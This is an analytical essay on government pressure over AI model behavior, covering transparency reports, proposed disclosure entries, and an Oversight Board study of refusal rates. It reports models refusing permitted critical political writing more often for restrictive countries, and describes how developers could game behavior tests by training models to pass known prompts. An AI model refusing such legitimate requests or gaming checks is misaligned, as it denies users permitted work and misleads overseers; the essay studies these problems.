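If AI developers counted only requests that mention a law, they could leave out most of the important ones. An official can nearly always cite one of the developer's own rules instead, because those rules determine how the model writes every answer. Omitting such requests would therefore be a bigger problem for AI than for platforms, whose rules determine which posts may stay up.

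Informal pressure is the hardest kind of government pressure to count. A minister's phone call enters the statistics only if the employee who took it writes it down and someone at the company agrees that it was a request. The reports from Google, Meta and X have no category for calls or for hints about regulation. Outsiders therefore can't conclude from a low number of formal requests that a government leaves a company alone, because it may be applying pressure informally.

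### What Meta did with the Board's advice

The Oversight Board has pressed Meta for years about government requests that go uncounted. In a case about a post supporting Abdullah Öcalan, the imprisoned founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, it asked Meta to report how many removal requests governments base on Meta's own rules, and what happened to them. It asked for this again in two other cases, including the one about the drill track. In a separate opinion on COVID-19 misinformation, it asked for the numbers by country and government agency, including how many requests Meta approved and rejected.

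Meta now lists both recommendations as complete and plans no further updates on either, although it describes them as implemented only "in part". Its reports under EU law cover requests from member states that cite either Meta's rules or local law. It also publishes case studies and a report on the volume and outcomes of requests in Turkey, but not the worldwide count that the Board wanted. On health misinformation, it acknowledges that it doesn't identify every government request. The most detailed numbers cover places where a law requires a report, which suggests that regulation achieved more than the Board's advice.

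Meta's defense is that it removes content that breaks its rules "regardless of the source of the report". This has some merit, because it shouldn't matter whether a neighbor or a police officer reported a post that incites violence. But a government can search for its critics' posts and report every small violation while ignoring the same violations by its supporters. Each removal would then follow the rules, but the overall effect would be political, and only a count by agency could reveal the pattern.

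Meta has done better at notifying users. According to the company's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), notification rates rose over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. For content restricted under local law, they are now "approaching 100%". In most cases, the notice names the authority that made the request. Meta does not offer these notices in Mexico, Costa Rica, Colombia, Argentina, Brazil, Hong Kong or India, mainly for legal and regulatory reasons. India's exclusion is notable because it was among Twitter's five most frequent sources of legal demands. Turkey is not excluded, so Turkish users may well learn which authority complained about them, but Meta doesn't promise to share the order itself, which is what the groups that protested in October wanted.

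### What AI developers have copied

OpenAI and Anthropic publish transparency reports, but they have copied only the part of internet companies' reports that covers requests for user data. Police and other agencies make non-content requests for details such as a user's name or email address, and content requests for prompts and answers. In an emergency request, an agency says that somebody's life or safety is at risk.

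OpenAI received 37 such requests in the first half of 2024. The figures on its *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026 add up to 794, about 21 times as many.

| Developer and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 37 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
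| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 22 |

These numbers are still small compared with Meta's total of 374,516 for the first half of 2025, given in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. But investigators have evidently learned that chatbots keep useful records, and OpenAI's total more than doubled in the latest half-year.

The reports also show how the companies responded. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both content requests it received and for seven of 20 non-content requests. It also received seven requests to preserve data while an agency sought legal authority to obtain it. US law limits how precisely either company can report national security requests, so they give ranges, such as OpenAI's "0-249".

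Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports government requests to change what its models say. In November 2026, OpenAI's transparency page covered user data, child safety, its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act and an election compliance plan for Brazil, with no category for model behavior. OpenAI describes its policy on government requests as covering requests for information about users. Anthropic's report covers only user data. No other major developer appears to publish a count of requests to change a model's behavior.

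Google, Meta and X have longer experience with takedown reports and also offer chatbots, but their reports don't show whether governments have asked them to change how those chatbots behave. Meta's report covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Google's divides requests by product, so it could in principle include a request about Gemini, but the examples it describes involve links, ads, accounts and websites. In July 2025, a Turkish court ordered some of the chatbot Grok's posts on X blocked after Grok insulted President Erdoğan. X could count those posts as it would any user's. A request that Grok stop writing such posts would be much more consequential, but X's statistics have no category for it.

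OpenAI has disclosed at least one informal government request when it needed to explain something that customers would notice. Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners in June 2026 and said in its launch post that the US government had asked for this. The request concerned who could use the model, not how it answered. Customers would have asked about the limited release even if OpenAI hadn't explained it, but they might never notice a change in how the model discusses a president.

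Adding requests about model behavior to the existing reports would take little work. OpenAI already has a portal for government agencies, people who review their requests, and a table that it updates twice a year. A new row could start with the number of requests, the countries that made them, and how many OpenAI accepted. Even a row of zeros would be informative, because readers currently can't tell a developer that has received no such requests from one that doesn't report them.

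## Whether a change to a model can be reported the way a takedown is

A takedown request names something that already exists, such as a post or a link. The company can count it, remove it and send its author a copy of the order. A request to change a model concerns answers that the model hasn't written yet. If a ministry asks a developer to stop its model from discussing a border war, the change could affect essays, translations, jokes and travel advice, however users word their requests, and neither the ministry nor the developer can list every affected answer. Developers therefore can't simply extend a report designed for links to cover chatbots.

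### One request, 10,000 answers a day

A simple count would be misleading. In a hypothetical example, Country A gets a search engine to remove 1,000 pages in six months, while Country B gets a chatbot developer to add one filter rule. If the chatbot gives 5 million answers a day in Country B and the rule alters 0.2% of them, it changes 10,000 answers a day, or about 1.8 million in six months. A transparency report would list 1,000 removals for Country A and one request for Country B.

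Counting altered answers would fix this comparison but distort others. Suppose Country C asks for a warning about a common banking scam, and the warning then appears in 5% of the 5 million daily answers there. That is 250,000 answers a day, 25 times as many as in Country B, although the warning hides nothing. Country D has the model refuse questions about a village's contaminated well. People ask only 50 such questions a day and the model refuses 40, so anyone sorting countries by volume would probably overlook Country D.

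The share of relevant questions affected is more informative. In Country D it is 80%. If people in Country B ask 12,500 questions a day about the forbidden subject, the share is 80% there too. A report should include both the share, which shows how thoroughly the restriction suppresses a subject, and the volume, which shows how many conversations it affects. The report also has to name the subject, because a scam warning and censorship could produce the same numbers. For a change made by fine-tuning, the developer would have to estimate both numbers from tests.

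### Changes that nobody clearly requested

Many changes result from general laws. The Global Network Initiative includes copyright and data protection laws among the binding rules that shape AI, although legislators wrote many of them for other purposes. A developer might make dozens of changes to comply with one statute without hearing from an official, so an entry should be able to cite a law instead of a requester.

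Anticipatory compliance, in which a developer restricts its model before any government asks, is harder to report. The developer may want to protect a license or avoid a dispute, and only the motive distinguishes this from ordinary caution. It may partly explain the refusals the Oversight Board found, since the Board suggested that companies might have weighed the risks and liabilities, according to the Associated Press.

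A change can also favor officials without any known request. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that users discovered in February 2025 that a new system instruction had briefly blocked Grok from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Trump was president at the time, and Musk was advising him. xAI, which Musk owns, blamed an employee.

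One workable test is whether anyone at the developer justified a change by citing a government's laws, its likely reaction, or its control over contracts and market access. An assessor could look for this reasoning in design documents and messages. The test would miss a contractor who grades answers about a king a little more cautiously without being told to, but any reporting rule probably would. Developers could partly make up for this by regularly publishing comparisons between countries. The Board asked models seven questions about both restrictive and permissive governments, requesting things like critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest. A developer could ask the same questions of every new model and publish the refusal rate for each government, even if it didn't know what caused the differences.

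Informal pressure makes it hard to decide what counts as a request. *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global outrage due to sexualised AI photos* (Lhomedet, 2026) lists reactions from the European Commission and nine countries in January 2026 to sexualized images of real people that Grok had produced. India sent X a formal notice to take the images down and report back within 72 hours. Britain's regulator made "urgent contact" with X and xAI, while Germany's media minister appealed to the Commission instead of the company. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.

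Depending on how broadly a request is defined, the count could include only India's notice or all ten reactions. Grok limited image generation to paying subscribers during the same period, but outsiders can't tell which governments, if any, caused the change. The most accurate entry would describe the change once and list every contact that preceded it, including phone calls, with the date, the agency and what the official wanted.

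### Changes that are hard to isolate

Developers usually release many changes together. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared how two releases of Grok answered questions about abortion from users with different political identities. The newer release was more likely to answer conservatives, and the content of its answers had changed considerably. According to the study, outsiders can't observe whether xAI intended these changes or whether they were side effects of other training decisions.

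The developer can learn more by fine-tuning the model twice, with and without the examples it wrote for a government, and comparing the results. This should be affordable for a few hundred examples. Testing the effect of leaving documents out of the original training data would be far too expensive, because the developer would have to train the whole model again. In that case, the developer could report the combined effect of all the changes in the release and list the ones a government requested.

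A company that builds on another firm's model can also inherit restrictions without receiving a request. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model with published weights, avoided many subjects that China censors. After experts listed about 300 censored topics, the search company Perplexity trained R1 further to answer questions about them and released that version in February 2025. So a downstream company can sometimes find inherited restrictions and report them as inherited. Most small companies can't afford this work, and it would be more efficient for the original developer to supply its disclosures with the model. If that developer's government forbids disclosure, tests by downstream companies may be the only source of this information.

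Later changes to a model could also accidentally weaken or remove a political restriction, or extend it to subjects that no government mentioned. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly recommends urgent medical help 85% of the time, and 90% of the time after an update. Then an unrelated instruction to reason step by step reduces the rate to 20%. The paper defines a behavioral shift as a change larger than a stated threshold. With a threshold of ten percentage points, only the drop to 20% would qualify.

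Restrictions may spread to other countries too. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that the models in the Board's study often cited local laws when refusing requests, even though the requests came from Australia, where those laws don't exist.

These cases suggest keeping separate records of requests and changes, and linking them where they are related. A refused request would have no linked change, and neither would a change made under a general law have a linked request. Several requests could lead to one change, or one request to several changes. The developer would keep each change record open until the restriction ended, and would retest the restriction on each new version of the model.

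### Existing change logs

Researchers have asked for such records for years. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gives developers a point for a change log that describes each change, preferably under a new version number, clearly enough for a technical reader. But *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine developers and found that the eight that published release notes covered launches and prices much more consistently than changes in the behavior of existing models. Only two developers specifically identified changes relevant to safety, such as different refusals or filters.

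A change to a model can also go unnoticed when its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it replaced the underlying model through ten documented releases in 19 months. An entry stating that "deepseek-chat" refused certain questions in March might not describe the model using that name by summer. Abraham and Bucknall looked only at public evidence, so a developer with a poor score may still keep careful private records. A single rater assigned the scores, and a co-author audited them.

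The best public logs that developers keep cover system instructions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that two of eight developers, Anthropic and xAI, published these instructions for their leading models. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows these texts, has reorganized Anthropic's archive so that readers can compare versions line by line. In April 2026, he called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the instructions for its public chatbots, so xAI may have stopped, or he may not have counted it. Anthropic's archive doesn't cover products that customers build on its models.

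Even a public archive may be incomplete. Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, and xAI blamed several instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending the politically correct. Willison could not find that instruction in the history xAI had published. He recommended that xAI publish instructions automatically whenever it starts using them, because its manual process had evidently failed.

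The text of an instruction also doesn't show who wanted it. In April 2026, Willison quoted an OpenAI instruction for its coding tool that barred the model from mentioning goblins, gremlins or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. It matters little who wanted that instruction, but if it were about a royal family, readers would want to know whether a government had requested it.

### Measuring the difference

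A developer can measure a change by giving the same prompts to the model before and after. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, includes a simple measure of this kind:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, and *g* is the type of outcome a version of the system produces, such as an answer or a refusal. *D* is the probability that the outcome differs between two consecutive versions. If the outcome changes from an answer to a refusal for 114 of 200 test prompts and stays the same for the rest, *D* is 0.57.

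Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of the difference between versions is noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when researchers repeated their questions. A *D* of 5% might therefore be only noise. The developer should first test the old version against itself and publish that result next to the comparison.

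The prompts also have to concern the right subject. In the invented example, Country B's rule altered 0.2% of answers. In a test of 1,000 ordinary prompts, the rule would alter about two answers, too few to notice among the 28 or so that would differ anyway because of the model's 2.8% self-disagreement. A test of 200 questions about the forbidden subject would easily detect the rule, but outsiders can write those questions only if they know the subject. A measurement is therefore much more useful if the developer also describes the request.

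OpenAI already tests successive models against its Model Spec and publishes a chart of the results, so a large developer can repeat fixed tests over time. But the tests include so few examples for each rule that they would probably miss a restriction covering only one family or party. OpenAI also says a small part of the apparent improvement between models comes from judging older models by newer rules. To avoid this problem, a disclosure entry should use the same prompts and scoring instructions for the model before and after the change.

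*RADE* acknowledges that *D* can't detect changes in content if the type of outcome stays the same. For example, a model that starts praising a minister still counts as answering. To measure emphasis, a person or another model has to score the content of each answer, such as by how much of it is criticism. This requires more judgment, so the developer should publish the scoring instructions and some of the answers.

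Journalists have already tested how changes to a model's instructions affect its answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters gave Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, along with the system instructions that xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July 2025, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions and, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025), to the left on about a third. A single average could have hidden these opposite shifts. The business version of Grok, which didn't have the public version's instructions, gave much more neutral answers, so the instructions probably caused much of the slant. The reporters could recreate earlier versions only because they had the old instructions.

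*Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a more systematic way to use a model's answers to detect ideological steering. In one part of the study, the researchers tested the method on a version of Grok 4's published instructions that they had rewritten to favor a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the method works with long, realistic instructions, but this part tested only one rewritten version.

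### Two fictional entries

The table shows how a developer might report a harmless request and a censorious one. Both countries and all the details are invented.

| Field | Orvania | Tessaria |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Health ministry, by letter | Interior ministry, by phone and then by letter |
| Legal basis | None; the request was voluntary | State Dignity Act, Article 12; no court order |
| What it asked for | Give the national poison hotline in answers about poisoning | Refuse questions about the president's family businesses; call the Reform Party extremist |
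| Developer's reply | Agreed | Agreed to refuse the questions within Tessaria; declined to call the party extremist |
| Layer changed | System instructions | A filter for Tessaria and 300 fine-tuning examples |
| Products and countries | Consumer chatbot in Orvania | Consumer chatbot; intended for Tessaria only |
| Dates | Request 4 May; in force 20 May | Call 3 March; letter 9 March; in force 2 April; review after one year |
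| Measured effect | Answers with the correct number rose from 31% to 97% on 200 prompts about poisoning | Refusals of 200 prompts about the businesses rose from 3% to 88% in Tessaria and from 3% to 21% elsewhere; refusals of 200 prompts about other corruption cases rose from 2% to 19% in Tessaria |

The Orvanian entry is easy to write and read. The Tessarian entry shows two side effects that the agreement alone would not reveal. The developer meant to restrict answers only in Tessaria, and its filter applied only there. But the fine-tuning examples changed a model that people in other countries also use, so some of those people now get refusals too. The model also refuses more questions about corruption cases that the ministry never mentioned. Testing only the forbidden subject within Tessaria would have missed both effects, so the test prompts should cover related subjects and other countries.

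In its reply, the developer accepted one of the ministry's two demands. A count would have to record this as either one partly accepted request or one acceptance and one refusal, and the choice would affect the developer's compliance rate. The written entry avoids this problem by describing both demands.

### What a developer could leave out

Developers could have good reasons to withhold part of an entry, but the reasons and the costs vary by field.

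| Field | When withholding may be reasonable | What the reader would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | An official's name in most cases; the agency if naming it would endanger staff | Whether the request came from, say, the police or an election authority |
| Legal basis | Rarely, unless the order itself is secret | Grounds for deciding whether to appeal, and to whom |
| What it asked for | Exact terms that would help people evade a safety filter | A way to tell whether the developer did more than the government wanted |
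| Developer's reply | For a limited time, if a refusal would put staff at risk | Evidence that the developer ever refuses |
| Layer changed | Technical methods, but not the name of the layer | A clue to where side effects might appear |
| Products and countries | A classified system | Whether the reader's own answers may have changed |
| Dates | Exact days during a criminal investigation | A way to compare the right versions, or to notice that a change came just before an election |
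| Measured effect | Dangerous prompts, and some reserved for later checks | A way to check the developer's description |

If a developer can publish only two fields, it should publish the request and the measured effect. Leaving out the agency would make an entry less useful, but readers could still learn what had changed. They would learn almost nothing from an entry that left out both the request and the effect. From the measurement alone, readers could see that the model had become less willing to discuss the president's family, but not that a ministry wanted this. They also need the measurement because the request doesn't show how the change affected people outside Tessaria.

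A developer should also mark the fields it withholds, since a reader might otherwise take a blank under "legal basis" to mean that the government cited no law.

### Vague entries and easy tests

Companies could write entries that are accurate but useless, such as "adjusted political content to comply with local law". Social media companies have had similar freedom in what they report, which is partly why their reports are hard to compare. To avoid this with AI, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) proposes a uniform set of indicators set by someone other than the developers. An outside body could also decide which fields a disclosure entry must contain and write the test prompts.

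The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides part of a format for reporting such changes. The Future of Life Institute notes that signatories are asked to list the topics on which they intend a model to refuse instructions, and to provide the system prompt. A list of topics is more specific than a general statement about local law, but it doesn't identify who wanted each refusal.

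Developers could also avoid writing an entry by calling a change too small to matter. Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers that would leave less room for this. A developer would have a fixed period to log any change, whatever its size, to components such as system prompts and filters. It would update its documentation if the model's behavior on a large set of prompts changed by more than a set threshold. A larger change in abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation. The proposal's numerical thresholds are only illustrative, and developers would probably lobby for high ones.

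Developers can also game tests. A developer that knows the prompts could train its model to answer them normally while refusing similar questions. It could also make part of a change before running the "before" test, to make the difference look smaller. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, though they accept that this won't completely prevent gaming.

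The best reply to this objection is that other people can repeat a measurement, which they can't do with a vague statement. But they would need access to both versions of the model, and developers retire old ones. Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents and keeps earlier versions available, so the technical problem is solvable. None of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one described in a published evaluation. Six have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

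For now, checks on closed models depend largely on the developer's cooperation. An independent assessor could keep access to a frozen copy of the earlier version while an entry remained open. If only officials can use a model, the assessor would probably be the only outsider able to run the checks.

Publishing exact measurements could prompt a government to demand further changes. If the developer reports a refusal rate of 88%, Tessaria's interior ministry can see that 12% of the questions still get answers, and it might ask the developer to block those too. The added risk is probably small, because the ministry could test a public chatbot itself. If the developer has good reason to expect such a demand, it could publish a range, such as "more than three quarters", and give the exact figure to the assessor.

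## Whether the public would find out without disclosure

Disclosure would matter much less if the public usually found out about government requests anyway. Officials sometimes announce what they want, journalists obtain leaks and contracts, and anyone can test a public chatbot. The known cases give some idea of how well these methods uncover requests.

### Who revealed the known cases

| Case | Who made it public | What the government wanted | What the company did |
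|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi, India, 2024 | A minister | Compliance with Indian law | Google apologized, and Gemini stopped answering the question |
| Grok's insults to President Erdoğan, Turkey, 2025 | Prosecutors and a court | Blocks on particular posts | xAI said it was removing offensive posts and acting against hate speech |
| Chatbots' voting advice, Netherlands, 2025 | The data protection authority | An end to voting advice | Unclear |
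| Grok's sexualized images, 2026 | The governments of India, Indonesia and Malaysia | Removal of images, and safeguards | X and xAI restricted image generation in stages |
| Models for the Pentagon, 2025–2026 | The Intercept, through a lawsuit | "Minimal refusal rates" | OpenAI says it rejected the wording |
| A version of ChatGPT for the UAE, 2026 | Semafor, mostly from unnamed sources | Reportedly, local speech restrictions and perhaps a political line | OpenAI confirmed only that the version was for government use |
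| GPT-5.6, United States, 2026 | OpenAI | A limited first release | OpenAI agreed, but objected to the practice |

Officials spoke openly when they were reacting to answers that people could already see. Screenshots of Gemini's and Grok's output had spread before any minister or court acted, and the Dutch regulator published its own test of the chatbots along with its request. In the UAE and Pentagon cases, a government wanted to specify in advance how a model would behave, and the public learned of it only because somebody leaked or sued. This pattern is what one would expect if governments publicize their complaints and keep their specifications private. However, seven cases can't establish a rule, and the list can't include requests that nobody has revealed.

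Even in the public cases, the reason for a model's behavior can be unclear. The Indian minister's complaint, for example, may not have caused Gemini's refusals. In March 2024, a few weeks after the complaint, Google announced that Gemini would stop answering some election questions in India, which was about to vote, and it applied similar limits in other countries. A question about Modi could have triggered that rule even without the complaint. That month, the Indian government also told platforms to get its permission before offering unreliable AI models to the public, then dropped the permission requirement two weeks later. Some or all of these events may have influenced Google.

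The Turkish order named particular posts, which X could block one by one. The order's effect on Grok itself is harder to trace. xAI changed Grok's instructions that week but didn't say whether the Turkish order was one of its reasons. The company was also facing criticism over the chatbot's antisemitic posts, and a Polish minister had said he would report xAI to the European Commission.

About a week before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority reported that it had tested four chatbots with invented voter profiles. The chatbots recommended one of the same two parties more than half the time, whatever the profile. In an unusually clear request, the authority called on developers to prevent people from using their chatbots for voting advice. Anyone could read the request and the reason for it, but any replies from the developers are much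 harder to find.

In the dispute over Grok's images, the public heard about X's promises mainly from the governments that had received them. Indian officials told reporters that X had admitted mistakes, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. Indonesia restored access to Grok in February after X sent a letter describing the steps it would take. Without seeing the letters, outsiders can't tell whether X promised each government the same thing, or whether any promise covered more than sexualized images.

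### The request that OpenAI announced

In its launch post for GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, OpenAI wrote that the US government had asked it to limit access. It also wrote that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and had told them which partners were taking part. OpenAI complied but argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default". According to Fortune (2026), the company was also working with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases".

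Other accounts gave the government a larger role. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Citing Wired, The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* reports that OpenAI executives described sending the government a list and getting feedback on it. Altman wrote on X that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

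The launch post described telling officials who the partners were, but Altman reportedly told staff that officials had to approve them. If that was accurate, someone who had read only the post would have underestimated the government's control. So a developer's disclosure can be truthful and still need checking, preferably against the text of the request.

OpenAI did not name the partners, and the government's criteria for approving them are unclear. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that it had strengthened the model's protections against sensitive cyber requests. It presented this as its own safety work, so readers can't tell whether officials had also discussed what the model should refuse.

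Disclosure probably did OpenAI little harm in this case. Earlier that month, the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models, so customers who couldn't get GPT-5.6 already had reason to suspect the government was responsible. Disclosure also let OpenAI comply with the request while arguing against the practice in public, which a developer can't do if it keeps the request confidential.

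### The Oversight Board's experiment

Outsiders can look for the effects of a request even if nobody discloses it. In March 2026, the Oversight Board gave seven prompts to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. One prompt asked for a protest flyer and another for a satirical limerick, both critical of a leader or institution. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to protest against them. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against them and for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

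The Board chose Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey as its restrictive jurisdictions. All five actively enforce laws that punish criticism of the authorities, and Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, rates them "not free". The permissive group was Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which either lack such laws or hardly enforce them. Both groups include monarchies, so a general reluctance to mock kings couldn't easily explain the whole difference.

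For each jurisdiction, the Board named four targets: an office, a person, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole. It repeated every prompt five times, for a total of 14,000 attempts, of which 13,524 produced a response. The prompts were in English and came from an Australian internet address. Australia is in neither group. A model that refused to criticize the Thai king was therefore not applying the law of the user's own country.

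People labeled 1,090 of the answers as refusals or non-refusals, and the Board used these labels to build automatic classifiers to label the rest. On 390 new answers, the classifiers agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. Evasive answers, such as a flyer that praised its target or a limerick without criticism, also counted as refusals.

On average, the models refused 34% of requests for critical material about restrictive jurisdictions and 14% of those about permissive ones. Using a statistical model that accounted for differences between the AI models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times higher for restrictive jurisdictions, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1. The whole interval is above 1, so there is little doubt that there was a difference in this sample, but the interval is wide enough that the size of the difference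 is very uncertain.

The other prompts produced no such gap. The models refused 41% of requests for opinions in both groups. They refused 92% of requests involving violence for restrictive jurisdictions and 94% for permissive ones.

Models vary widely around the average for critical material. The table lists the eight models for which the Board gives both figures, under the Board's shorthand names ("Claude Sonnet 4" is Claude Sonnet 4.5).

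| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Google makes both Gemini models, but only one shows a gap. If Google had promised a government that its models wouldn't criticize a king, both would probably show one. The difference makes a company-wide promise less likely, though Google could have adjusted only one model.

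The refusals also follow the law less closely than the averages suggest. Turkey enforces its insult laws vigorously, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote all five flyers against President Erdoğan and refused all five against the king of Cambodia. Taiwan, a democracy with strong speech protections, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. A model that had learned only where criticism is illegal would treat Taiwan like Japan. Perhaps models have learned to treat anything close to the dispute between China and Taiwan as sensitive.

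When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments and to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. The advice against protest may reflect caution rather than flattery, since 133 of the 232 responses that gave it in restrictive jurisdictions mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 in permissive ones. DeepSeek-V3 seems more partisan, since all 60 of its opinions about Chinese leaders and institutions were favorable.

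### Weaknesses in the experiment

The flyer prompt said at the start that there was a protest in the country concerned. A model might reasonably hesitate to write a flyer against the Thai king for use in Thailand, where someone could go to prison for distributing it. A demonstrator in Brisbane, the Board's own example, faces no such danger, but the Board did not test that situation. It could check fairly easily whether the danger explains the refusals by repeating the prompt with the protest in Australia. Most models refused fewer limericks than flyers, which is consistent with concern for protesters but also with a general reluctance to help with political campaigns.

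The Australian address also limited what the experiment could find. If a developer restricts its chatbot only for users in Thailand, a tester in Australia gets the ordinary answers. The Oversight Board also did not test the apps that most people use. It says it wanted to examine the underlying models, so it reached them through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services with those services' safety filters turned off. But a developer would probably carry out a government's request for a local restriction through a filter or a system instruction in the local product, and this experiment would miss both. A model that had a refusal rate of 0% in the experiment could therefore still censor answers in Thailand, while a rate of 59% does not show that a government requested a change.

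Ten jurisdictions is also a very small sample. The restrictive ones differ from the permissive ones in many ways besides their laws, including how much English-language satire of their leaders exists for a model to learn from. The Board tried to reduce the effect of fame by asking about offices as well as named people, but it did not analyze the types of target separately.

The report also appears to contain a clerical error. The Board writes that Gemini 3 Flash never refused a request for critical material, but its table comparing Taiwan with other permissive jurisdictions gives that model a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan. The table would match the text if the rows for the Gemini and DeepSeek models were swapped, and the two OpenAI rows seem to be swapped too. The overall averages don't depend on this table, and Claude Sonnet 4's figures are consistent with the text, but anyone quoting another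 model's figure for Taiwan should be careful.

No developer appears to have answered the study publicly, though some of the questions it raises would be easy for a developer to settle. Google could explain why its two models behave so differently, and Anthropic could say whether it trained Claude to avoid flyers that might endanger protesters. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Calvert (2026) argues that free-speech advocates should take the findings seriously, but he also calls the cause of the results an unresolved "black-box" issue.

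### Influence without a request

A government can shape a model's answers without contacting the developer. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) examines how this happens when models learn from text that a state has written or controlled. Because no single experiment could trace the whole process, the paper combines six studies, five of them about China.

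Researchers first examined CulturaX, an open collection of web text that developers can use for training. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, overlapped substantially with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of this material just by blocking those sites.

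Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had memorized text from state-coordinated media. They gave the models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from that text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese-language web. Their training data therefore probably included the state-coordinated material.

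To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers trained an open model, Llama 2 13b, on additional Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news and ordinary Chinese web text moved the answers the same way, but less, which suggests that the scripting has an effect beyond that of the language. However, the experiment doesn't reproduce commercial training. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, by the same team, cautions that recently added documents influence a model more than older ones.

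The team then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language had prompted each one. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to the government 75.3% of the time. On other questions, the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance. A further test using questions from real users gave similar results.

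The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favorable to those in power when answering in the local language than in English. The models tested are now old, but Messing, one of the researchers, reports the same pattern in current ones. Across 38 countries, he found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and the pro-government tilt of the local-language answers, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. Even a correlation this strong doesn't prove the cause, because countries with little press freedom may share other features, such as less online text in their languages.

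The researchers have no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence the models, though they expect some to try. Tang (2026) reports in *Meta Oversight Board study* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded to requests for comment on the study.

If the researchers are right, a developer could publish every government request and still leave out an important form of state influence, because that influence involves no request to the developer. Their findings also make it risky to infer a request from a slanted answer. When ChatGPT describes the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English, a deal with Beijing is far from the most likely explanation.

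### Why a refusal does not reveal its cause

When the Oversight Board asked Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer against the king of Thailand, the model replied that it couldn't produce content that criticized the king or violated lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to royalty. At least three things could have produced this answer.

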